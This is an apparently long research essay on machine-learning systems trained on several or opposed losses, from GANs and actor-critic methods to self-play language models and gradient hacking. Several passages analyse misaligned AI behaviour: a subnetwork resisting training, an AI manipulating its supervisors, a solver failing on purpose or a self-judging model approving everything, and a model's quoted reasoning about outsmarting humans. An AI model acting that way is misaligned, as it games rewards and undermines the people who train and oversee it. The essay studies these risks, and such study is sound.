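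Byrnes made a similar objection. The programmer and the AI understand "diamond" differently, so an AI that pursues its own understanding will look to the programmer as if it is exploiting a loophole. Leaving the programmer out of the description only hides this conflict. He also suspected that Turner was really arguing against simple graders that never change.

Turner replied to Byrnes that he meant systems in which the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimises. Against Shah, he argued that values can be imperfect in ways that a grader can't. He pictures a person's liking for sweets as thousands of small habits, and losing several of them wouldn't stop the person liking sweets. Such values guide the search for plans, instead of being what the search is directed against, as a grader is. An agent that wants diamonds will therefore try to avoid plans that would fool it about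 diamonds, because it would end up with fewer of them. Shah was not persuaded, because he thought an agent with slightly wrong values would pursue the wrong thing just as hard.

In a later exchange, one of Turner's defenders argued that a system with a grader needs both a grader that the actor can't fool and an actor that aims at its grades, whereas a system with direct values needs only an actor with the right values. Shah answered that both designs depend on engineers judging accurately what the AI is doing during training. They need this ability to instil the right values, and it already gives them most of what a good grader requires. The defender still preferred direct values but accepted that they weren't obviously better.

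Shah seems right that the conflict is between the AI and its designers, and that changing the architecture doesn't remove it. But Turner's example matters for any pair of actor and evaluator. His actor receives grades and never diamonds, so nothing that happens in the world corrects either part. In ordinary actor-critic training, the actual rewards provide that correction. The two parts can work together or fail together, depending on whether the evaluator keeps learning from what the system is supposed to achieve.

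### Designers' purposes, functions and goals

The people who build a GAN include both networks because they want images. In this sense every separate-loss system has one purpose, but the purpose belongs to the designers. A state that wants just verdicts may pay for both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, but its single purpose doesn't show that the two lawyers want the same verdict.

The function of a part is harder to identify, because two processes shape a discriminator. Gradient descent adjusts its parameters according to how well it tells real images from generated ones, and engineers keep a discriminator in the training program because generators trained against it produce good images. Butlin's account traces a feature's function to whatever effect made the feature persist. On this account, the structures inside the discriminator have the function of telling real images from generated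 ones, but the discriminator as a whole has the function of improving the generator.

The discriminator's own task, telling real images from generated ones, can conflict with its job in the system, which is to help the generator learn. The $R_1$ penalty discourages the discriminator from drawing a steep boundary around real images, even where a steeper one would separate them better from generated images. Engineers accept this loss in the discriminator's performance because the generator then learns more reliably.

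Causal models offer one way to approach the question of whether the whole system has a goal. *Discovering Agents* (2022) analyses an actor and critic that make a single decision. The critic predicts a reward for each action, and its utility depends on how well the prediction matches the actual reward. The actor picks an action, and its utility is the critic's prediction for that action. If the world responded differently to actions, the critic would follow a different rule, but the actor would do so only if the critic's predictions also changed. From this, the paper concludes that the system contains two agents.

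It also warns against a simpler diagram in which only the critic is an agent. In that diagram, the state of the world and the reward don't lie on the path from the critic's decision to its utility. A standard incentive analysis would therefore imply that the system isn't trying to influence either, which is wrong for a system that learns to collect reward.

An actor and a critic can together adapt to a change in rewards, though neither could do so alone. The critic doesn't choose actions, and the actor's utility is based on the critic's predictions rather than actual rewards. Suppose there is a reward of 1 behind the left door and 3 behind the right. The critic learns these values, and the actor goes right. Then someone swaps the rewards. If the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor keeps going right and gets 1. If the critic relearns the values, the actor switches to the left door and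 the system gets 3 again.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses the actor-critic system as a simple example of a collective agent because neither part maximises the reward, but the system as a whole still seems to pursue it. The paper presents a diagram with a single agent as a valid abstraction of the diagram with two. This single agent pursues the reward, unlike the lone critic in the misleading diagram. The same system can therefore be correctly described as two agents or as one, depending on the level of detail.

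One can apply the same test to GANs and reward-model training, although neither paper's actor-critic example covers them. If engineers replace a GAN's training photographs of cats with photographs of dogs but freeze the discriminator, the generator's training will still favor cats. If both networks keep training and the training is stable, the generator will learn to produce dogs, even though the two losses are opposed. If raters change their minds about what makes a good answer, a policy trained against a frozen reward model won't adjust until someone retrains the reward model.

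By this test, whether a system's losses are opposed doesn't determine whether it has a goal. But the test is easy to pass, because it requires only that the system would adjust if its target changed. Butlin requires a system to learn to choose outputs for the sake of later reward. An actor-critic system does this, but a standard GAN doesn't, because each generator update holds the discriminator fixed. Shea's requirement of coherence excludes some GANs for another reason. The Dirac-GAN, for example, responds to the data at every step but keeps circling the right answer without settling on it.

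### What remains at deployment

When training ends, engineers usually keep the generator, the actor or the policy and discard the component that evaluated it, which ends the conflict between them. All the parameters of the remaining network were trained on the same loss at any given moment, although another component may have kept changing that loss.

Removing the critic may also remove the goal. If someone swaps the rewards behind the doors after the engineers have removed the critic and stopped training, the actor will keep going to the right-hand door. The actor and critic together could learn to choose the other door, but the simple actor alone can only repeat what it learned. A more capable policy might notice the change and adapt if training had given it that ability, but knowing that it once had a critic wouldn't tell us whether it could. The actor also keeps the effects of its evaluator's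 mistakes. A policy that learned to pad its answers because a reward model overrated length will keep padding them after the reward model is gone.

Some systems keep using the evaluator after training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, the reward model chooses among the policy's answers to every question. Each question then starts a new search for a high score, and a frozen reward model can't learn from the errors that the search uncovers. Turner's argument fits this arrangement better than ordinary training, even though neither network has to want anything. The selection procedure corresponds to his actor, and the number of answers determines how hard it searches.

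Byrnes suggests a case where designers might want to keep separately trained parts in the finished system. He imagines an advanced AI trying to invent a better solar panel, with one part working on the design and another choosing what to say to its human supervisors. If the same reward trains both parts and the AI ends up caring too much about solar panels, it may use what it says to manipulate the supervisors into letting it continue. He would therefore train the part that chooses words on a separate signal for clear and honest communication. He has no detailed plan for this, and he warns that the parts might try to trick or hack each other.

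Here the separation would protect people from the system's other aims, much as a critic's separate loss protects its predictions from the actor. The deployed system would also lack a single purpose by design. The supervisors might prefer this, since an AI would be less safe if every part of it worked toward inventing solar panels, even though it would be more unified.

### Conflict in an organism

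The sperm-killing X chromosome spread because it gained at the expense of the fly's other genes, whereas engineers add a discriminator to help train the generator. The discriminator gains nothing comparable by defeating the generator. If it rejects every image with complete confidence and the generator stops learning, engineers will abandon the run or change the design.

Engineers also copy designs from one GAN to another, and they choose which to copy by image quality. They reuse a discriminator's design when the generators trained with it make good images, and they reuse a generator's design for the same reason. The two networks have opposed losses within a training run, but their designs both succeed through the quality of the images, much as two genes under fair meiosis both succeed through their carrier's offspring. Anyone who compares a GAN with an organism therefore has to say whether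 training or the selection of designs corresponds to evolution.

Animal brains may be a closer counterpart to separate-loss systems than conflicting genes are. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution has built many specific cost functions into the brain, each training different parts of the cortex. Byrnes, who holds a similar view, thinks that early sensory processing learns purely by prediction, and that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the main reward, learn little or nothing. If they learned to maximise their own reward signal, they could raise it without the animal achieving anything. Neuroscientists have not settled these hypotheses.

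Byrnes's best example is a young bird learning its song. One part of its brain controls the singing muscles, and another decides whether to practise or forage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that song quality runs from 0 to 1 and foraging always earns a reward of 0.4. If both parts are rewarded for song quality, a beginner who sings at 0.2 earns more by foraging, so it stops practising and never improves. Now suppose the muscle-controlling part is rewarded for song quality, while the deciding part earns 1 minus that quality whenever the bird practises. The beginner's deciding part then earns 0.8 for practising, so the bird keeps practising until its song reaches 0.6. Byrnes reports, citing neuroscientific work from 2011, that songbirds evolved a solution of this kind, with separate signals for the two parts.

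During practice, these two rewards are as opposed as the losses in a zero-sum game. Every improvement in the song lowers the planning part's reward for practising. If that part also controlled the muscles, it could keep the song bad and earn 0.8 indefinitely. The bird learns to sing because each part controls only its own choices. Yet genes that benefit equally from the bird's reproduction could have built both signals, since a bird with both leaves more offspring than a bird with only one. The bird could therefore satisfy Okasha's condition with two opposed rewards in its brain.

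## What happens when several losses train the same weights?

In the songbird's brain, each reward trained a separate part. In many machine-learning systems, two or more losses train the same weights, so a step that lowers one loss can raise another. These systems lie between a GAN and a single-loss classifier like AlexNet.

### Gradient reversal

Suppose an engineer wants a classifier for objects in photographs but has labels only for computer-generated pictures. The classifier may rely on features that real photographs lack, such as unnaturally clean edges. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, proposed training the network to drop any feature that distinguishes the two kinds of picture. Their feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses this list to predict the object, and a domain classifier uses it to predict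 whether the picture is generated or real. The label predictor learns from the generated pictures, and the domain classifier learns from both kinds.

With $L_y$ for the label predictor's loss and $L_d$ for the domain classifier's, the three updates are

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \eta \frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \eta \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}$$

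where $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier. The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ trains the shared layers to make the domain classifier fail. With a plus sign, they would learn to make generated and real pictures look more different, because that would make the domain classifier's job easier.

Standard software computes all the gradients in one backward pass from one loss. To use it, Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the forward pass, this layer leaves the features unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. The program then needs only one line for the loss:

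$$L = L_y + L_d\big(R_\lambda(\text{features})\big), \qquad R_\lambda(x) = x, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dx} = -\lambda I$$

They call $R_\lambda$ a "pseudo-function" because the two equations that define it are incompatible. A function that returns its input has a derivative of 1, but the other equation sets the derivative to $-\lambda$. The line of code therefore gives a number, but training doesn't follow that number's gradient.

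An invented example with two parameters shows the difference. A single feature has strength $f$, and the label loss is $(f-1)^2/2$, so the feature is most useful at $f = 1$. It also reveals the domain, because its value is $f$ on generated pictures and $-f$ on real ones. The domain classifier multiplies it by $d$ and has the loss $\log(1+e^{-df})$. At $f = d = 1$, the line of code that adds the two losses gives 0.313. An ordinary gradient step would raise both parameters and lower this sum. With reversal, $\lambda = 2$ and a step size of 0.1, $d$ rises to 1.027 but $f$ falls to 0.946, and the sum rises to 0.322. This increase is intended, because the engineer wanted training to weaken a feature that gives away the domain.

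The symmetry test rules out any other function as a common loss. If $m$ is the mixed derivative of $L_d$ with respect to $f$ and $d$, the off-diagonal entries of the update field's matrix are $-\lambda m$ and $m$. They have opposite signs, as in the opposed pair, so no common loss exists unless $m$ is zero.

The feature extractor and the label predictor do share the loss $L_y - \lambda L_d$, because the label predictor has no influence on $L_d$. The domain classifier is trained against them, much as a discriminator is trained against a generator, but here all three are parts of a single network. Without the label loss, the extractor could make the domains indistinguishable by giving every picture the same features, which would be useless for recognising anything.

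In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) tested gradient reversal on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of 150 labelled points each, and an unlabelled copy rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the labelled points correctly but misclassified some of the rotated ones, while the network with reversal classified both sets perfectly. The ordinary network also had a domain classifier, but that classifier sent no gradient back to the shared layers, so the improvement came from the reversed gradient.

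### A weighted sum of losses

Actor-critic systems often share layers without any reversal. The shared layers turn an observation into features, one small output layer (called a head) gives the actor's action probabilities, and another gives the critic's prediction. When PPO trains such a network, it minimises a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{actor}}(\theta) + c\,L_{\text{critic}}(\theta)$$

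This is a genuine loss for each batch of experience. PPO first uses the critic's predictions to calculate how much better each action did than expected and what the critic should have predicted. It then holds these numbers fixed while it updates the network, so it adjusts every weight to reduce the same function. It recalculates the numbers for the next batch, which changes the function slightly.

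Formally, then, the network has one loss at a time, but the shared weights may settle at a compromise between its two terms. Suppose a shared weight $w$ has an actor loss of $w^2$ and a critic loss of $(w-1)^2$. Training on the sum $w^2 + c(w-1)^2$ ends at $w = c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for $c = 1$ and 0.9 for $c = 9$. If the actor and critic had separate copies of the weight, the copies would end at 0 and 1, and $c$ would affect only how fast the critic's copy learned.

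The choice of $c$ therefore matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting rewards but poor for improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

### Conflicting gradients

Researchers often detect such disagreements by taking the gradient of each loss on the shared weights and computing the cosine of the angle between them:

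$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\,\lVert g_2 \rVert}$$

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) counts two gradients as conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. For example, let two shared weights have the gradient $(2, 1)$ on the actor's loss and $(-2, 2)$ on the critic's. Lowering the second weight reduces both losses, but lowering the first reduces the actor's and increases the critic's. The gradients' dot product is −2 and their cosine is about −0.32, so they conflict.

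The product also appears in the formula for cross-effects. With a step size of 0.1, a step on the critic's gradient alone would raise the actor's loss by about 0.2. But training takes a step on the sum, $(0, 3)$, which lowers the actor's loss by about 0.3 and the critic's by 0.6. If the engineer triples the weight on the critic's loss, the summed gradient becomes $(-4, 7)$, and the same step size raises the actor's loss by 0.1 and lowers the critic's by 2.2. The cosine is −0.32 in both cases, so we can't tell from a negative cosine whether either loss will get worse.

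The 2020 paper's remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the example with the tripled weight, the actor's gradient becomes $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the critic's becomes $(-3.6, 7.2)$. A step using their sum lowers the actor's loss by 0.45 and the critic's by about 2.2. This step is no longer a gradient step on the weighted sum of the losses, so a network trained this way isn't strictly a single-loss system, even though its losses add up to a single loss.

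The paper reported substantially better learning, but later work cast doubt on the explanation. *Recon* (2023) counted gradient conflicts during training and found that methods of this kind reduced their number only slightly in some cases and increased it in others. Its own method gives each task a separate copy of the weights where conflict is greatest. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that gradient conflict correlated poorly with a network's performance on its tasks.

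Conflicting gradients don't by themselves show that a system has more than one purpose, because a single loss can produce them too. Two photographs in a classifier's training set, for example, can pull the same weight in opposite directions. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) compared gradients from different tasks with gradients from different training examples, and found no sign that those from different examples were better aligned.

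Most conflicting gradients in a summed loss seem better described as trade-offs. Like the mutations with opposite effects on body size that Gardner and Ubeda discuss, they needn't involve a conflict of interests. When PPO's actor and critic share a weight, that weight is updated using the gradient of the summed loss, and no opposing weight has a loss that improves when the actor's term gets worse. Gradient reversal is different because the domain classifier has its own weights, which are trained to lower a loss that the shared layers are trained to raise.

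### Separate features for actor and critic

If sharing forces a compromise, giving the actor and critic separate networks should help, unless each benefits from features trained by the other's loss. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduces PPG, a method that alternates between two phases to get the benefits of both separate and shared networks. In the first phase, PPG trains the policy and the critic as separate networks. In the second, it trains the policy network to predict rewards as well, with a penalty for changing the policy's action probabilities. This gives the policy network features useful for prediction without letting the critic's loss interfere with every policy update.

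"Phasic Policy Gradient" compared PPG with a carefully tuned version of PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. PPG needed less experience to learn in nearly every game. Separating the training of the policy and the value function also showed that their losses had been limiting each other. PPO, which used the same number of passes over each batch for both, worked best with three. In PPG, one pass was almost always enough for the policy, while training the value function on stored data kept helping up to about six passes.

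The second phase could interfere with the policy, and performance suffered if it came too often. But the networks didn't have to be separate. Another version of PPG did almost as well with a single network for the actor and critic, using a stop-gradient to keep the critic's loss from changing the shared layers while the policy was training. The timing of the critic's updates to the shared weights mattered most.

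*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines what the two networks learn, using the example of a system that inspects parts on an assembly line. The system earns a reward for each correct decision to accept or reject a part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The actor needs to represent only whether the current part is defective. If the system always decides correctly, the critic needs to represent only how many parts are left, since each will bring the same reward. That count doesn't indicate whether to accept the current part, so a policy given only the critic's features would do best by rejecting every part.

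A shared network could store both facts, but if its capacity is limited, it may keep the wrong ones. Garcin and colleagues measured what information the features contained after training with PPO on Procgen. The table gives the change in information when they replaced shared features with separate ones.

| What the features reveal | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level is being played | −20% | +35% |
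| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features specialised in actions, and the critic's in predicting rewards and how the game would develop. The actor benefits from having less information about the training level, because a policy that recognises individual levels may memorise them and fail on new ones. Separation helped even though it doubled the number of feature layers to train. A separated network outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so a shortage of capacity can't fully explain the shared network's worse performance.

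Cobbe and colleagues had described sharing between the actor and critic as crucial in Procgen, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Garcin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Training the actor to predict rewards helped in PPG, which used large and varied batches for this training, but plain PPO improved when they completely removed the influence of reward prediction on the actor. Reward information seems to help the actor when it holds across levels and harm the actor when it is specific to the training levels.

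The critic still influenced the actor when the two had separate weights. The separate actor's features contained 37% more information about future reward than shared features did, although no gradient from the critic's loss reached the separate actor. Either the actor had become better at extracting this information, or its policy had led it to observations that contained more of it. In PPO, the fraction of the available information that the actor extracted hardly changed, which favours the second explanation.

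Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic's scores steer the policy towards data that make the critic's learning easier. When they gave the critic extra training objectives, this bias generally worsened the system's performance. Some objectives improved the critic's predictions but kept the policy from becoming optimal, so components can conflict even when they have separate weights. An accurate critic doesn't steer its actor wrong, but a critic that is still learning can lower its own loss in ways that make the actor worse, even without a gradient that rewards this.

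### A proposer and a solver in one model

A language model can play two roles with the same weights, because the prompt determines the role. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model to invent programming exercises and solve them. As proposer, the model usually writes a short program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to find the correct output. As solver, it gets part of this information and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

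The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reward the proposer, the model attempts each exercise several times, eight in these experiments. If $\bar r$ is the fraction of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.25 for an exercise that the solver gets right six times out of eight, and 0.75 for one that the solver gets right twice. If the solver never succeeds, the proposer receives nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as exercises of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, for exercises that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts.

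As in the songbird's arrangement, one role earns 1 minus the other's success. If at least one attempt at an exercise succeeds, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward sum to 1, so a higher reward for one means a lower reward for the other. But both roles share the same weights, and as the solver improves, the proposer can earn more by setting harder exercises, from which the solver can learn more.

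This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for code from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The new score was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 existing problems. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

The opposed rewards account for only a small part of the improvement. Full training raised the score of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, so that the model still proposed exercises but wasn't rewarded for them, the score reached 45.4. They suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other in the shared weights, as tasks can in other networks, but they didn't test this.

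### What stops the roles from colluding?

If the same weights produce both the exercise and the answer, training might raise the rewards without improving the solutions. *Absolute Zero* prevents the simplest form of this by using a code executor, rather than the proposer, to supply the correct answers. A wrong answer therefore can't count as correct just because both roles produce it.

A less obvious safeguard is that the method credits each output only with its own role's reward. Zhao and colleagues write the objective as one sum, the proposer's reward plus $\lambda$ times the solver's. Suppose training followed the full gradient of that sum with $\lambda = 0.5$. An exercise solved in every attempt would contribute 0.5, while one solved once in eight would contribute $0.875 + 0.5 \times 0.125 \approx 0.94$. The solver would then learn to fail exercises it could solve, because doing so would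 keep the proposer's reward high. In the actual method, the solver gets no reward for such failures. The proposer's reward depends on the solver, but no gradient flows through that dependence, so the effect is the same as a stop-gradient even if the code doesn't contain one.

The proposer could still exploit its reward formula by writing exercises with essentially random yes-or-no answers. The solver would succeed about half the time however long it practised, and the proposer would earn about 0.5 for each exercise. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice to check that it gives the same output, and they forbid a list of software modules that includes random-number generators and tools for scrambling data. These measures make such exercises harder to write, although a program could still scramble its input with ordinary arithmetic.

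The executor also checks only answers, not the reasoning behind them. A Llama model trained by this method produced reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This is one of a few odd examples, and there is no evidence that the model acted on it. But a reward for correct answers does little to discourage such passages.

### Judging its own answers

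Some methods have no executor. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method that Zhao and colleagues mention, one model writes answers and also serves as the reward model. If a model that answers 60 of 100 problems correctly is rewarded whenever it approves its own answer, it can get full marks by approving everything, without improving its answers. A separate reward model can also overrate answers, but here the same update changes both the answers and how the model judges them.

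The incentive changes if the model is instead rewarded for judging correctly, and something outside the model determines which answers are right. If 60 of 100 answers are right, approving them all would earn 60 marks, and only accurate judgements would earn the full 100. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking its own solutions made it about as good at producing solutions as ordinary training did, with better reasoning. The paper also describes training both skills together, as separate but complementary objectives.

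This wasn't guaranteed. A model rewarded only for accurate checking could make checking trivial by writing obviously wrong solutions, just as a critic in control of its actor could make the robot stand still. An engineer can guard against this by treating each solution as a fixed input when rewarding the judgement, so that writing an easily judged solution earns no reward. The update still changes the weights that write solutions, though, and only experiments can show whether it makes the solutions better, as it did here, or worse.

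*RL Tango* (2025) trains two policies in turns, a generator and a verifier. The generator writes a solution step by step, and the verifier writes a judgement of each step, which supplies part of the generator's reward. The known correct answer gives the verifier's training an outside check, so a verifier that approved everything would lose reward whenever the generator was wrong. The check is weaker for individual steps, because a verifier could reach the right verdict on a whole solution while objecting to the wrong step, and the generator would then learn from that mistake.

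These systems depend mostly on the outside answer. Opposed rewards can keep the exercises from becoming too easy, and separate credit removes the reward for deliberate failure, but neither provides a way to distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that both roles accept.

### Training in stages on different losses

Even a language model that never judges itself has usually been trained on several losses, one after another. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked answers, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, it is trained on rewards from a reward model or from a program that checks final answers.

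These losses can score the same answer differently. If a worked example solves an equation by factoring, supervised fine-tuning makes factoring more likely and other methods less likely, but a program that checks only the result gives full reward to any method that works. Engineers sometimes use both losses at once, which brings back the problem of conflicting gradients. *GTA* (2025), which trains language models to classify text, computes the cosine between the supervised and reinforcement-learning gradients. When the cosine is negative, it keeps only the reinforcement-learning gradient.

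Training on losses in stages can give a different result from training on their sum. Suppose a first stage minimises $(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$ and a second stage minimises $(x-3)^2$. If each stage runs to completion, training ends at $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, whereas training on the sum would end at $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. The second stage overrides the first on $x$ but leaves $y$ unchanged, so the finished system is still partly a product of the first loss, which no longer trains it.

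All the weights in such a model may be trained on the same loss at any one moment, but they are trained on several over the whole of training. Few current language models are therefore strictly single-loss systems, and the closest are those that have only been pre-trained. Even a model that skips supervised fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues' did, has been trained on more than one loss, because reinforcement learning still starts from a pre-trained model.

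Staged training also makes it harder to say what a trained part is for. If a part's function is whatever made it persist, as Butlin holds, the value of $y$ gets its function from the first loss and the value of $x$ from the second. A language model may likewise contain some features that pre-training built for predicting text and that nothing in later training favored changing, along with others that reinforcement learning reshaped to earn reward.

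## Can conflict also arise in a network trained on one loss?

Testing the single-loss premise directly requires a network in which all the weights are trained on the same loss, such as AlexNet or a language model that has had only pre-training, rather than a system with separate losses. Several things can look like conflict in such a network. Two useful circuits, meaning groups of weights that together carry out a computation, may need the same limited space. Two circuits may do the same job in different ways, so that one grows as the other shrinks. Or two parts may work towards different results, so that progress towards one sets back the other. Only the last would show that the network has more than one purpose.

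### A subnetwork that raises the loss

The best argument for the premise is that weights, unlike genes, don't leave copies of themselves. A sperm-killing X chromosome succeeds by leaving more copies of itself, even if the fly carrying it has fewer offspring. A weight has no separate measure of success that could improve while the loss gets worse.

One can still imagine a group of weights that protects itself. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in 2019 in *Gradient hacking*, which gave the idea its name. A gradient hacker is a subnetwork with its own aim that behaves in a way that makes training preserve that aim. In the usual picture, which EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes as confused, the subnetwork makes the output worse whenever its aim isn't met, so that gradient descent can lower the loss by serving that aim.

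*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that such a subnetwork wouldn't last under ideal gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates how every weight affects the loss, including the subnetwork's own. If the subnetwork raises the loss, the same training step changes its internal weights, its connections to the rest of the network and the parts it targets.

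An example with three parameters shows this. The rest of the network contributes $m$ to an output that should be 1, and a saboteur adds $gh$, where $h$ is the strength of its internal machinery and $g$ is the strength of its connection to the output. The loss is half the squared error. At $m = g = h = 1$, the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers all three parameters to 0.9, the output to 1.71 and the loss to 0.25. With further steps the output settles at 1, with about 0.58 coming from the rest of the network and about 0.42 from the former saboteur, so gradient descent has removed the harm but kept the part that caused it.

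Having lowered the loss earlier doesn't protect a sabotaging subnetwork from being changed either, because gradient descent keeps no record of past contributions. The subnetwork also can't protect itself by making the loss rise sharply whenever it is changed. The gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so gradient descent takes a normal step even if that step will do so, and later steps bring the loss back down.

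Conjecture contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, which make random variants of a whole network and keep those that score well. If one part of a variant lowers the loss by 5 and another raises it by 1, the variant still beats a network with neither, so the harmful part can spread along with the useful one. Gradient descent would strengthen the useful part and reshape the harmful one. In this respect, genetic algorithms are much closer to biological evolution.

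The argument assumes supervised training on examples drawn independently from a fixed source, so that the network's outputs can't affect what it sees next. It also assumes that gradients reach every part of the network. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways:

- Engineers usually cap the size of updates. If a weight of 1,000 can change by at most 0.001 per step, bringing it to zero takes a million steps.
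- Each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples, so a subnetwork might raise the loss on some and lower it on others in such a way that the effects on its own weights cancel.
- Where the loss hardly changes with the weights, a harmful part could survive a whole training run.
- A stop-gradient can shield a part completely.

Conjecture expects engineers to be able to spot most of these, but not the cancellation within batches.

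The post relies mainly on reasoning. Its author also tried and failed to build a toy gradient hacker by hand, but that could just reflect a lack of creativity. Another post, *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, similarly argues that if a model decides to hack its training, the gradient also acts on the parameters that produced this decision. It describes hacking as most plausible where a small change could redirect the rest of training, for example at a saddle point. Neither argument applies to a part of the network that doesn't worsen the training loss.

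### Networks that influence their own data

In *Partial Agency*, Demski uses free riding to explain why a network usually won't answer one question slightly worse to make a later one much easier. In his words, it "fails to successfully coordinate with itself". Suppose the pattern of weights behind the worse answer loses 0.1, and the easier question brings a gain of 1. If 20 patterns can answer the easier question equally well, each gets about 0.05 of the credit, so the pattern behind the worse answer loses more than it gains. Patterns that don't worsen earlier answers in this way then take over.

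All the weights have the same written loss here, but each update follows the loss on one question at a time. It leaves out the effect of one answer on the next question, as if there were a stop-gradient in the outside world. If the network can't influence its data, there is no such effect and the failure can't happen. Demski's example therefore doesn't meet the conditions of the argument from shared gradients. Reinforcement learning assigns credit across time, so it can train a network to coordinate its answers, but it also lets a gradient hacker steer the data it will be trained on.

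Later in the *Partial Agency* series, Demski describes a more destructive case. A Bayesian learner holds many hypotheses and raises the probability of those that predict events better than the others. Suppose the hypotheses can also influence events, for example by writing messages in a log that people read. A hypothesis then gains more probability by causing events that only it predicts than by making the world easier to predict, which would help all the hypotheses equally.

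In an invented example, two hypotheses each start at 50% and normally assign a probability of 0.8 to whatever happens. The first then causes an event to which it had assigned 0.5 and its rival 0.05. Bayes' rule raises the first hypothesis to 91%, but the learner's combined prediction gave the event only 0.275, so its loss is 1.29 instead of the usual 0.22. Like the sperm-killing X, the hypothesis has gained a larger share, in this case of a learner whose prediction was worse than usual.

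These hypotheses don't share a loss, because Bayes' rule updates the weight of each hypothesis according to its own prediction. But a shared loss wouldn't have prevented the manipulation. If gradient descent adjusted the mixture of the two hypotheses to lower the loss of the combined prediction, it would also shift weight towards the first, which predicted the event better. The manipulation works because the learner updates as if its hypotheses didn't affect its data, when in fact they do.

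Demski considers whether this could happen in a neural network. On one view, a large network works much like a collection of small subnetworks, and training mostly strengthens those that started out well by chance. These subnetworks might then compete as the hypotheses do. He warns that the analogy is imperfect, since gradient descent gradually modifies one hypothesis instead of keeping many in competition.

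### Memorising and generalising circuits

Competition between circuits is easier to find. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, so it answers them perfectly but fails on new ones. After much more training, it learns to answer new ones too.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 such questions, and each network trained on only some of them. The loss was

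$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers. The second, called weight decay, penalises large weights. The two terms can pull a weight in opposite directions, but training adjusts every weight to reduce the same sum.

Their explanation is that a memorising circuit forms quickly, while a generalising circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning it needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. Suppose the right answer needs a total score of 10, made up of $w_M$ from the memorising circuit and $w_G$ from the generalising one, with a penalty of $(4w_M^2 + w_G^2)/2$. Using the memorising circuit alone gives a penalty of 200. The lowest possible penalty is 40, with 2 from the memorising circuit and 8 from the generalising one. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by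 shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, long after the network has started answering every training question correctly.

The theory also predicts that memorising should be the more efficient solution only below some critical number of training examples, because a memorising circuit has to store every extra example, whereas a circuit that can add doesn't change. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the questions and then continued on a smaller set. When that set was below a certain size, accuracy on the questions they had left out fell sharply to near zero, even though the set contained nothing new. As the theory predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to that size.

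When the training set is near the critical size, a network can keep both circuits. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least 6 networks ended with middling accuracy on new questions, and one of these reached 83%. The researchers deliberately looked for such cases and found them only in modular addition.

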